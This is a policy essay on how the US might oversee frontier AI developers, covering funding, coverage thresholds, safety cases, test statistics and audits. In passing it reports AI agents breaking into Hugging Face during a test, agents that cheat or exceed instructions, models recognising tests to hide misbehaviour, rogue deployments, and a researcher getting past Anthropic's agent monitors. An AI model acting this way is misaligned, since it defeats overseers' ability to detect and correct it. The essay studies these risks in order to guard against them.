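These ratings are judgements, and a well-written statute could change several of them. The choice depends on whether influence from the White House or from the companies is the greater danger. To overrule a commission, a president usually has to do something visible, such as dismissing a member, and voters can eventually replace the president. Companies, by contrast, may leave no evidence when they soften a technical rule in a drafting committee.

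For this reason, the best US form is probably a commission with the power to approve models, with technical staff employed on terms closer to an industry body's. It would do badly under a president determined to wreck it, but so would the government supervisor on which an industry body depends. Thomas agrees that Congress could in theory give a direct regulator industry funding and freedom from civil-service pay rules, but objects that it never has and creates supervised industry bodies instead.

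### What it would cost

The following illustrative budget is for a body of 200 people overseeing six developers. Thomas suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer, and the budget assumes that specialists would accept $600,000, including benefits, to work in the public interest. Other staff cost $250,000 each.

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resident teams | 8 specialists at each of 6 developers | $28.8 million |
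| Central testing staff | 60 specialists | $36 million |
| Investigation unit | 20 specialists | $12 million |
| Rule-writing, legal work and administration | 72 other staff | $18 million |
| Computing for tests | 5,000 chips running all year at $2 an hour each | $87.6 million |
| Secure offices, networks and travel | 20% of the pay bill | $19 million |
| Reserve | One large investigation | $10 million |
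| **Total** | | **$211.4 million** |

A resident team needs eight people because keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five, and the team also has to read the records and attend drills. The computing is 5% of that used for the 100,000-chip training run in the earlier example on stopping costs.

The total would be about $273 million at $1 million per specialist and about $158 million at $250,000, though many posts might stay empty at the lower salary. Halving the computing would cut the original total to about $168 million. Security may well cost more than the table allows because, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out, a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

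Even the cheapest version costs almost 16 times CAISSI's whole budget, which would pay for about six weeks of the computing in the table and no staff.

### Levies, appropriations and fees

Congress could fund the body through annual appropriations. Companies would then have no direct control over its money, and elected politicians would have to defend the spending in public. But Congress could also reduce the budget in any year, and a small agency with few voters behind it is easy to cut.

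A standing source of money spares an agency the annual budget vote, but the agency's own leaders can still refuse the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. The next year, the bureau's acting director, chosen by the president, declined to draw the next instalment.

Fees make the companies that need reviews pay for them. If the six developers each submitted five models a year, each review would have to cost about $7 million. That's affordable for a company that spent $300 million training a model, but heavy for a new company with a smaller one. A worse problem is that the body would lose income by ordering a pause. If the pause halved the number of reviews, the loss would be about $106 million a year, which is more than the body's entire payroll. Hourly fees, like those the US nuclear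 regulator charges, have the opposite fault of rewarding slow reviews.

Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, who would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it, including those running foreign and open-weight models on US machines. If those companies sold $200 billion of AI computing a year, a levy of about 0.11% would cover the whole budget. Splitting the budget equally among six developers would cost each about $35 million, and any one of them could cause trouble by refusing to pay.

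Thomas wants the law to set upper and lower limits on the levy as a share of spending on computing. These limits would stop a hostile supervisor from cutting the body's funding too far, but a crash that halved spending on computing would still halve its budget, possibly just as developers were cutting their own safety teams. The body therefore needs a reserve that would cover perhaps a year of its own spending. Its income would also rise whenever the industry grew, which gives it a mild incentive to favour growth.

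A mixture of congressional funding and the levy seems best. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that industry money should not pay for deciding what counts as "safe", although companies could fund shared testing equipment. In the budget above, Congress would then provide $18 million for rules, legal work and administration, and the levy would cover the rest.

### Pay and protection against capture

Regulatory capture rarely requires a bribe, because an inspector who hopes to work for a developer may stop asking awkward questions. Paying specialists $600,000 or more makes leaving less tempting, but a developer can also offer shares that might be worth millions. The body could require staff to sell any shares in AI companies when they join, and to wait a year or two before working for a developer they had inspected. A long wait would put off good applicants, so the body might have to keep paying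 former staff during it. Moving resident staff to a different developer every few years would also help, though they would know each developer less well.

Thomas would let companies lend engineers to the committees that draft technical rules. The oversight body needs their knowledge, and the arrangement seems acceptable if they never inspect their own employer and the public can see who drafted each rule. He also suggests licensing the developers' own safety officers. An officer who could lose a professional licence for signing a flawed evaluation has a reason to resist a manager who is rushing.

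Thomas would require a new independent governor to win majority support from the industry governors as well as from the existing independent ones. He wants people whom the industry respects, but this safeguard looks like a mistake because it would let the industry reject anyone it feared. The independent governors could instead choose their successors after hearing the industry's objections.

Capture can also happen through control of information. Developers now give evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, so an evaluator that annoys a company may see less of its next model. A legal right of access would end that pressure. A duty to publish findings by a deadline, leaving out details useful to attackers, would make it harder for a company or the White House to suppress them. Thomas also has the supervisor decide which developers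 the rules cover, because established companies could otherwise define the coverage to suit themselves.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the next Congress

The White House is due to give its own answer around 1 February 2027, when the Super Intelligence Force's 120-day reporting deadline expires. Jay Clayton leads the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group reports directly to the president and his chief of staff (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence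 Force* (Stan, 2026).

The task force is therefore a poor model for an oversight body, and its job of keeping America ahead in AI conflicts with judging the risks, much as the old Atomic Energy Commission's promotion of nuclear power conflicted with regulating it. The task force's report could still matter. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor describes outside auditors who would report to company boards, while officials could still check compliance and enforce the rules. He said officials would not simply wait for companies to report on their own safety work. Clayton chaired the SEC, which oversees FINRA, from 2017 to 2020, so he knows FINRA well and might favour a similar body for AI, though he hasn't said so.

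Congress may prefer to build on an existing agency. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January, would have NIST write the safety standards, with continuous testing by government and independent experts, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. But NIST has never been a regulator, and CAISI's troubles happened inside it.

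Creating any new body also requires the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, but an override takes 290 and 67. He suggests attaching AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. A spending bill could include a larger budget for CAISSI, and raising it to the British level would take about $70 million more a year. The same bill could require CAISSI to publish its findings, which would cost almost nothing.

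## Deciding who is covered and what must be shown before a model proceeds

An oversight body with money, staff and independence can still achieve little if the law is vague about which companies answer to it, when they have to stop for a check, and what they have to prove. OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proposals on these points eight days apart in June 2026. The two companies agree on most of the paperwork but disagree on whether the government should be able to keep a model off the market.

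### Compute, spending, revenue or capability

Training compute is the easiest threshold to apply. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, and whoever rents out the chips can check. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a model at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million to train. Anthropic (2026) proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ in its Advanced AI Framework, which would cost about $14 million.

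But the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives handles this badly, because it would only allow the under secretary for AI security to raise the thresholds. The under secretary would have to review them at least every two years and consider advances in efficiency when doing so.

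Spending on AI development is a good sign that a company is trying to reach the frontier, even if it has nothing to sell yet. But a spending test depends on accounting, and it misses anyone who steals or downloads a capable model. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer that doubles its safety budget moves closer to the threshold for heavier duties.

A company's revenue indicates how widely customers use its products and whether it can afford to comply, but is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are, especially unreleased ones.

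Measured capability is the criterion closest to what legislators care about. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules that would apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. But nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone has trained and tested it, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to test thoroughly.

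Khan (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their successors. Her paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's June blueprint of the same title. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term.

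A workable law would probably use compute to decide who must notify the regulator, and test results to decide how heavy the duties are. It would also let the regulator lower the compute threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers by compute, revenue and spending. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors it, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Act covers only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The higher tiers also require both revenue and spending above set amounts over the previous 36 months.

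| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, undergo a yearly compliance audit, summarise risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed assessor judge whether safeguards are adequate |

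A developer that has trained a model above the compute threshold, with $200 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending, belongs in the large tier whether those figures are its totals for the past 36 months or its amounts for each of the past three years. In the second case, the totals are $600 million and $9 billion. Raising its spending to $4 billion a year would eventually bring that total to $12 billion, but the developer would stay in the large tier unless its revenue also grew more than eightfold. An auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its own framework, but no licensed assessor would have to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

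Worse, a company with no revenue could spend $20 billion in three years on a model it uses only internally and remain in the lowest tier. It would not have to publish a report, because the act requires one only when a developer makes a model available to others. It would still have to report critical incidents, and the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against it.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer above the compute threshold is covered if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The example company is covered if it spends $3 billion a year, but not if it spends $3 billion evenly over three years, because its spending must exceed $1 billion a year, not just equal it. The Kill Switch Act would exempt the company in both cases because its revenue is too low.

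Because the FRONTIER Act counts all revenue, replacing "both" with "either" could put a large bank that trained one frontier model in the top tier on the strength of its mortgage revenue. Dropping the revenue test and keeping the spending test would be simpler. The drafters should also correct the definition of an affiliate, whose revenue and spending count towards the totals. Read literally, the definition covers only companies linked through an intermediary and leaves out directly owned subsidiaries.

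Any threshold affects competition. Khan compares the checks to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier tier. Whether this protects established companies depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the checks, and OpenAI's blueprint specifies neither.

### Before training, before internal use or before release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts its mandatory evaluation just before public release, when outsiders can test the version that customers will use. The FRONTIER Act requires less, since a developer may publish its report on the same day as the model and needs no approval for either.

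A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If it starts on 1 March, runs 10,000 agents around the clock and releases the model on 1 June, those agents will have worked for about 22 million hours by then. They may well have had access to source code and computing power that no customer gets, and a thief could have taken the weights at any point. An evaluation at the end of May would come too late to prevent an escape in April.

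OpenAI's experience is good evidence for an earlier check. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. In August OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It introduced a compulsory evaluation of its Astra model before broader internal use, according to Lehane. OpenAI's practice therefore went further than its June blueprint, which covers internal models only through periodic assessments.

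OpenAI's written policies were not entirely consistent about covering internal models. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not its release is planned. But the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its risk process to models released externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

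OpenAI found the failures only by using the model, so the same experience also supports an objection to strict early checks. If a rule had banned internal use until the model passed every test, OpenAI would not have found the failures until later. It is better to start with a few agents and few permissions, and to require evidence each time the developer wants to add more.

A check before training costs the developer least, because it has not yet paid for the run. There is no model to test, so the regulator can only check whether the company is ready for what it might create, by examining its weight security, sandboxes and monitoring. Smaller models can provide some evidence. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to study their behaviour and test its safeguards. This evidence is limited because a larger model may do things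 that none of the smaller ones did.

Staff time limits how many early checks a regulator can make. If a developer produces 50 internal versions a year and each review takes a team two weeks, that developer alone would keep two teams busy. The regulator could reduce this load by matching each review to how much is new in the version, as nuclear and aviation regulators do. The developer could check minor versions itself and keep records for inspectors.

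A check at release is still necessary because millions of users will try things the developer's staff did not, and some will want help with weapons or hacking.

### Advice, a power to block or a licence

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release a model even after a damning evaluation. The government's testing centre, at the time the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards once it had enough capacity, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision and would have to publish the centre's findings and its own response. If the centre missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

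Khan argues that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not a gate. The only remaining pressure on developers is publicity beforehand and liability afterwards. She considers this workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, which a lawsuit cannot undo. The deadline further weakens the requirement when the evaluator is busiest. If the centre can examine two models at a time and takes 30 days over each, it can evaluate about 24 a year. If six developers each submit five models in a year, at least six will be released unevaluated. A developer that expected a bad report could submit its model when the queue was longest.

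Khan suggests a time-limited extension when the centre misses its deadline. She also accepts that OpenAI's design has an advantage, since no single government office could censor a release. That protection is reasonable to want after the export controls of June 2026.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop a model's release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to aviation, where an aircraft must first pass technical inspections, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that publishing safety information, which several states already require, is no longer enough at the current pace of progress.

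Anthropic's framework is more cautious than the comparison suggests. It offers a set of options, and in the main one an agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

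The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to seek these remedies in court, with temporary measures when a catastrophe is imminent. The law could also bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk.

Under Anthropic's option, a model proceeds unless the agency finds a violation, whereas under type certification the manufacturer can't proceed until the regulator agrees. If a qualified evaluator wrongly cleared a model, officials who saw the mistake might have no power to act. The safeguard therefore makes the choice of evaluator extremely important, though it also makes political misuse harder. The agency might also be unable to stop a model that a company uses only internally. The framework calls for developers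 to assess the risks of internal use, but most of its remedies concern "deployment", and it is unclear whether that includes a company's own use.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in what they propose. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most start-ups, so the first charge is most plausible with regard to well-funded newcomers. OpenAI's blueprint would leave every release decision with the developer, which suits a company that releases models often.

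OpenAI's position had shifted somewhat by September. Lehane wrote that governments should establish shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop. But he still presented the June blueprint as the path to a federal law, and he did not say who would decide that a developer had failed to meet a bar. Because he left that open, the two companies remain divided on the main point.

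Licensing the developer would go further than either proposal. The regulator would set conditions for the whole company, such as working monitors and regular drills, and could suspend the licence if the company broke them. It would not have to prove that a particular model was dangerous, and the conditions could cover training and internal use. But suspending a licence could stop a company's safe products along with its dangerous ones, and a hostile government could use the threat of suspension to demand unrelated favours.

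Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company spending $1 billion a year. Congress could turn this register into a licence by adding safety conditions and a power to refuse approval.

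The best arrangement is probably to require approval for each new generation of models before wide internal use, combined with Khan's extension for missed deadlines. Small updates could go ahead once the developer gives notice. The developer would also need a quick appeal to a court, since it could lose a product that took a year to build if approval were wrongly refused.

### What a safety case has to show

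*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, to older safety-critical industries. The debate about using them for frontier AI is still new. In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training continues, which would put the check much earlier than its June blueprint did.

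A safety case starts with a specific claim, for example that 1,000 agents can write code inside the company without seriously harming anyone outside it. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the agents cannot reach other organisations' systems, and that staff would notice an attempt and stop it within a minute. Each claim needs evidence, such as an inspection of the network or the results of drills. The developer also has to list the assumptions behind the case and answer the best objections to it.

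The most useful part of a safety case may be its list of assumptions. A safety case for OpenAI's tests would almost certainly have assumed that the agents had no internet access. The forbidden access that staff saw in May would have contradicted that written assumption, and a good rule would have required the tests to stop until someone fixed the argument. Without a safety case, the observation was one more thing for a busy team to interpret.

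A safety case can also be well organised but wrong. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found in 2009 that the case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. AI developers are similarly tempted to assume that their model is safe, because they write the case after deciding they want to proceed. The reviewer should therefore have to write the strongest argument against the case, and someone outside the company should decide between the two.

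A company making its case before training continues would have to draw its evidence from the partly trained model, smaller models and tests of its own defences. None of these directly measures the finished model. The case is more convincing if it shows that the barriers would hold even if the model behaved badly.

### How many clean tests are enough

Many safety cases will include a claim that a model rarely does something harmful. Statisticians have a shortcut for checking such claims, called the rule of three. If a failure has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

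*p* = 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 such trials, the limit is 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails. Even 1 in 10,000 may not be good enough, since a service with a million sessions a day could have up to 100 failures a day.

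The trials also have to be independent. A developer that writes 300 tasks and runs 100 slight variations of each has 30,000 results. But if the model responds the same way to every variation of a task, the developer has learned only as much as it would from 300 trials, and the limit is 1% again.

The rule fails completely if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Let *r* be the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose that it always behaves well in those. Only the unrecognised tests are informative, so the limit becomes:

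*p* = 3/(*n* × (1 − *r*))

If a model passes all 30,000 trials but recognises 99% of them as tests, only 300 count, and the real failure rate could be as high as 1%. If it recognises every trial, the trials put no upper limit on the failure rate, however many are run. The developer usually doesn't know what share of the trials the model recognises. It can ask the model or look at its reasoning, but a model that hides its behaviour could also hide that it recognises tests.

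Developers can reduce the problem with more realistic tests, built from records of real work and mixed into ordinary tasks, although a capable model may still notice small differences. Monitoring real use helps more because it measures the behaviour that matters, but people are already exposed to the risk when it begins. This is another reason to begin internal use with few agents and few permissions.

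Tests can mislead even when the model isn't deceiving anyone. OpenAI's evaluations missed failures that appeared when its long-running model had more time to keep trying. Thousands of ten-minute trials without a failure would therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it works for days.

### Benefits against catastrophic risk, or a fixed limit

Even a perfect risk estimate does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this is the benchmark for the licensed assessors. Fathom praised the bill for setting one public standard without writing a testing method into law, which lets assessors improve their methods.

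The standard resembles one that Anthropic already applies to itself. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models outweigh the drawbacks for the world at large. The act would have outsiders check that judgement at the very large developers.

A model passes the test if *B* > *p* × *H*, where *B* is its benefits, *p* is now the probability of a catastrophe, and *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do. If a model would bring $50 billion of benefits in a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model passes as long as the probability is below 5% a year. If six developers each had a model just below that limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 26%. With a fixed annual limit of 1 in 10,000 for each model, the chance would be about 0.06%.

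The act's standard therefore allows a more profitable model to be more dangerous. This is hard to defend when customers and shareholders receive most of the benefits while everyone bears the risk. The highest acceptable probability also depends on which benefits count. If an older, safer model already provides $48 billion of the $50 billion, the new one adds only $2 billion, and counting only that addition lowers the limit from 5% to 0.2%. The act refers to a model's "anticipated benefits", so a developer could argue for counting the full $50 billion.

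A model could also pass without cheap precautions. Suppose its risk is 4% and a $10 million monitoring system would halve it. The system would prevent $20 billion of expected harm, but the model passes without it because its $50 billion benefit exceeds its $40 billion expected harm. The nuclear rule of keeping radiation as low as reasonably achievable was meant to prevent this kind of result.

A fixed limit, like those that nuclear and aviation regulators use, avoids these problems and is harder to bargain over. But it can also block a model whose benefits far exceed its expected harm. For example, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would forbid a model with $50 billion of benefits and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same catastrophe, even though its expected harm is $1 billion.

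The biggest weakness of a fixed limit is that nobody can measure such small probabilities for AI. If honest estimates for a model run from 0.01% to 10%, hardly any developer could show that it met a limit of 1 in 10,000, and the rule would amount to a ban. The benefits test has the same problem because it requires that probability too, along with estimates of benefits and harm. If the benefits justified a risk of up to 5%, assessors could approve or reject the same model depending on how optimistic they were. Any figure for the harm from an irreversible loss of control is also little more than a guess.

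A developer that falls short of the standard might still be able to run its model. The FRONTIER Act's penalties for very large developers cover failures such as not hiring an assessor, refusing access or misleading the government, but not inadequate safeguards as such. If an assessor reports that the risks outweigh the benefits, the developer has to describe how it intends to respond, but it can keep running the model unless the danger is imminent enough for an emergency order.

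A better law would combine the two approaches. It would cap the total risk from everything a developer runs, and no benefit would justify exceeding the cap. Below the cap, the developer would still have to take every precaution whose cost is reasonable for the risk it removes. The cap could start at a level that assessors can at least argue about with evidence, perhaps 1 in 1,000 a year, and become stricter as measurement improves. When the evidence is too weak to show whether a developer is below the cap, the developer should have to run fewer agents with fewer permissions until it can provide stronger evidence.

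## Auditing developers and checking their claims

A regulator approves a model on evidence gathered before the model went into wide use. Afterwards the developer changes its tools, permissions and staff, so someone outside the company has to check again. A compliance audit checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, while a judgement of adequacy checks whether that framework is good enough. A developer can easily pass one and fail the other. The only outside check that any US state has made compulsory for frontier developers is a compliance audit.

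### What an assessor does

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that software will freeze any agent within a minute after it tries to cross a monitored boundary, and that a named person will close each alert within 24 hours and give a written reason. An assessor who arrives a year later starts by establishing which models and months the audit covers and whether internal tests count. Narrowing this scope is the easiest way to get a clean report. An audit of OpenAI in June 2026 that covered only its public products would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face a few weeks later.

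The assessor then needs unredacted documents, read-only access to the logs, and a list of every system that runs the model. A developer may reasonably insist that outsiders read sensitive material on its premises. If it refuses to show something, the assessor should note the refusal in the report.

The assessor can easily test some promises by having harmless agents try to cross the boundary at times the staff on duty don't know in advance. If 50 attempts produce only 45 alerts, the log is missing about a tenth of such events, and any figure based on it is doubtful.

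If the log seems complete, the assessor can sample the records. Suppose it contains 20,000 alerts for the year, and the assessor finds six in a random sample of 300 that staff closed without giving a reason. That is 2% of the sample, and the true share is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%, or roughly 150 to 860 alerts. The assessor has to draw the sample, because 300 alerts picked by the developer would provide almost no evidence about the other 19,700.

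Interviews help explain the numbers. The log looks the same whether one careless employee left out all six reasons or a manager told the night shift not to bother recording them. The assessor should talk to duty officers without their managers present, ask them to describe the last real stop, and compare their answers with the records.

Each finding needs to include what the developer promised, what the assessor found, the probable cause, and a deadline for fixing the problem. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft but cannot change its conclusions. After the deadline, the assessor repeats the test, because a memo from the developer saying the problem is fixed also needs to be checked.

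### Good marks for a weak framework

In the earlier example, 1,200 agents each took one action every ten seconds. Suppose the framework gives the duty officer four hours to respond to an alarm, and the officer always meets that deadline. A compliance auditor would report a perfect record, even though the agents could take about 1.7 million actions before the officer responds.

Compliance audits can even reward developers for promising less. A developer that promises a response within five minutes and succeeds 95% of the time has failures to report, while one that allows itself four hours has none. Developers can also weaken a promise before they break it. ARI argues that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises, or found ways around them, in the past two years. Both the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law would require a developer to publish a justification within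 30 days of a significant change to its framework, which would make a retreat visible but not prevent it.

Adequacy is much harder to judge than compliance, because experts have no settled standard for it and two honest assessors could disagree. Another auditor can repeat a compliance check and should get the same answer. A regulator needs to assess both, and it can start compliance audits while it is still developing a standard of adequacy.

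### Which rules bind developers

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | Bill | Compliance audit every year | Would bind large developers |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Bill | Adequacy assessment at least every six months | Would bind very large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Compliance audit every year | Yes, above $500 million in yearly revenue |
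| California SB 813 | Law, criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Assessment by a state-designated organisation | No, developers may choose it |
| California AB 1405 | Law | State register of auditors | No, it concerns auditors |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | External auditor | No |

**The FRONTIER Act.** Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an auditor would report each year on whether a large developer had substantially complied with its framework. Very large developers would also need a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the framework was adequate. The IVO's work would cover models that a company uses only internally.

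The bill requires that IVOs get "timely access upon request" to records, which leaves a developer some room to argue about what is timely. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan instead promises access "at any time". The IVO's report would have to describe any important limit on its access. Any security rules a developer imposed on an IVO would have to be narrowly tailored, but the developer could restrict a compliance auditor's note-taking and copying more freely.

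An IVO would send its report to the developer and the under secretary for AI security at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. If the report arrived on 1 June, the developer would have until 15 June to answer the recommendations. The IVO would then have a week to say whether the answer was good enough. By 1 July the developer would have to send the under secretary a summary that included this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

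The bill requires faster reporting when an IVO finds a problem. If an IVO decides that an earlier clean finding no longer holds, it has seven days to file a supplementary report. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, not when it first sees the evidence, so an IVO that took a month to decide could still meet the deadline.

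**Illinois SB 315.** Illinois was the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits of them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

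The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has audit provisions close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but it gives auditors weaker access rights. It entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, while the federal bill also lists personnel and systems. An Illinois auditor might receive every document and still have no clear right to interview a duty officer or run a live test. The auditor would check whether the company's framework describes how it handles ten subjects, including cybersecurity and internal use, and whether the company follows the framework. The auditor would not be required to assess whether the methods work.

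Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek them, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026). Congress could override the audit requirement before the audits begin. Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the targets of the July bill's limits on state rules, although her November outline would spare stricter state laws. Illinois would let a developer comply with a designated federal law instead if that law required audits at least roughly as strict.

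**California SB 813 and AB 1405.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. California also uses the term IVO, but for something much weaker. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating auditors as IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one. A completed audit can count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, which gives a careful company some reason to pay for one.

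AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the responsible agency estimated an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

California has therefore started to organise a supply of auditors but does not require frontier developers to use them, while Illinois will require audits but does not license auditors. The two laws could work well together if developers hired California's IVOs for their Illinois audits, but the timing is awkward because California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois requirement begins.

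**The White House accord.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Scott Kupor has suggested that the auditors report to company boards. That would help directors who want to know about problems, but a board that didn't want to know could probably replace its auditor without breaking any law.

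### What METR was allowed to see

The best evidence about access comes from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information, such as how they use those models themselves. They also described their monitoring and reported some incidents privately, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

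METR looked for signs that agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

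The July break-in fits this assessment fairly well, since the agents went unnoticed for days but OpenAI could stop them. However, they were running in a test that OpenAI had started. METR had also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely cheated or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to. A good outside assessment can evidently identify a risk before it causes an incident, but this one didn't prevent the incident, and METR had no power to require changes.

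METR thinks examining a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than testing one model at its release, at least for the risk of misbehaving models. Its results support this, since much of the relevant evidence concerned how companies used and monitored agents internally. Some of that evidence had to be taken on trust, such as the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. These statements matter because monitors depend on that reasoning. An auditor with a right to inspect training records could check them.

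### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records. METR tried something close to this at Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent several weeks testing the software that monitors the company's agents. The test produced findings that no outsider could have learned from Anthropic's published framework. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitoring the researcher's own notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately.

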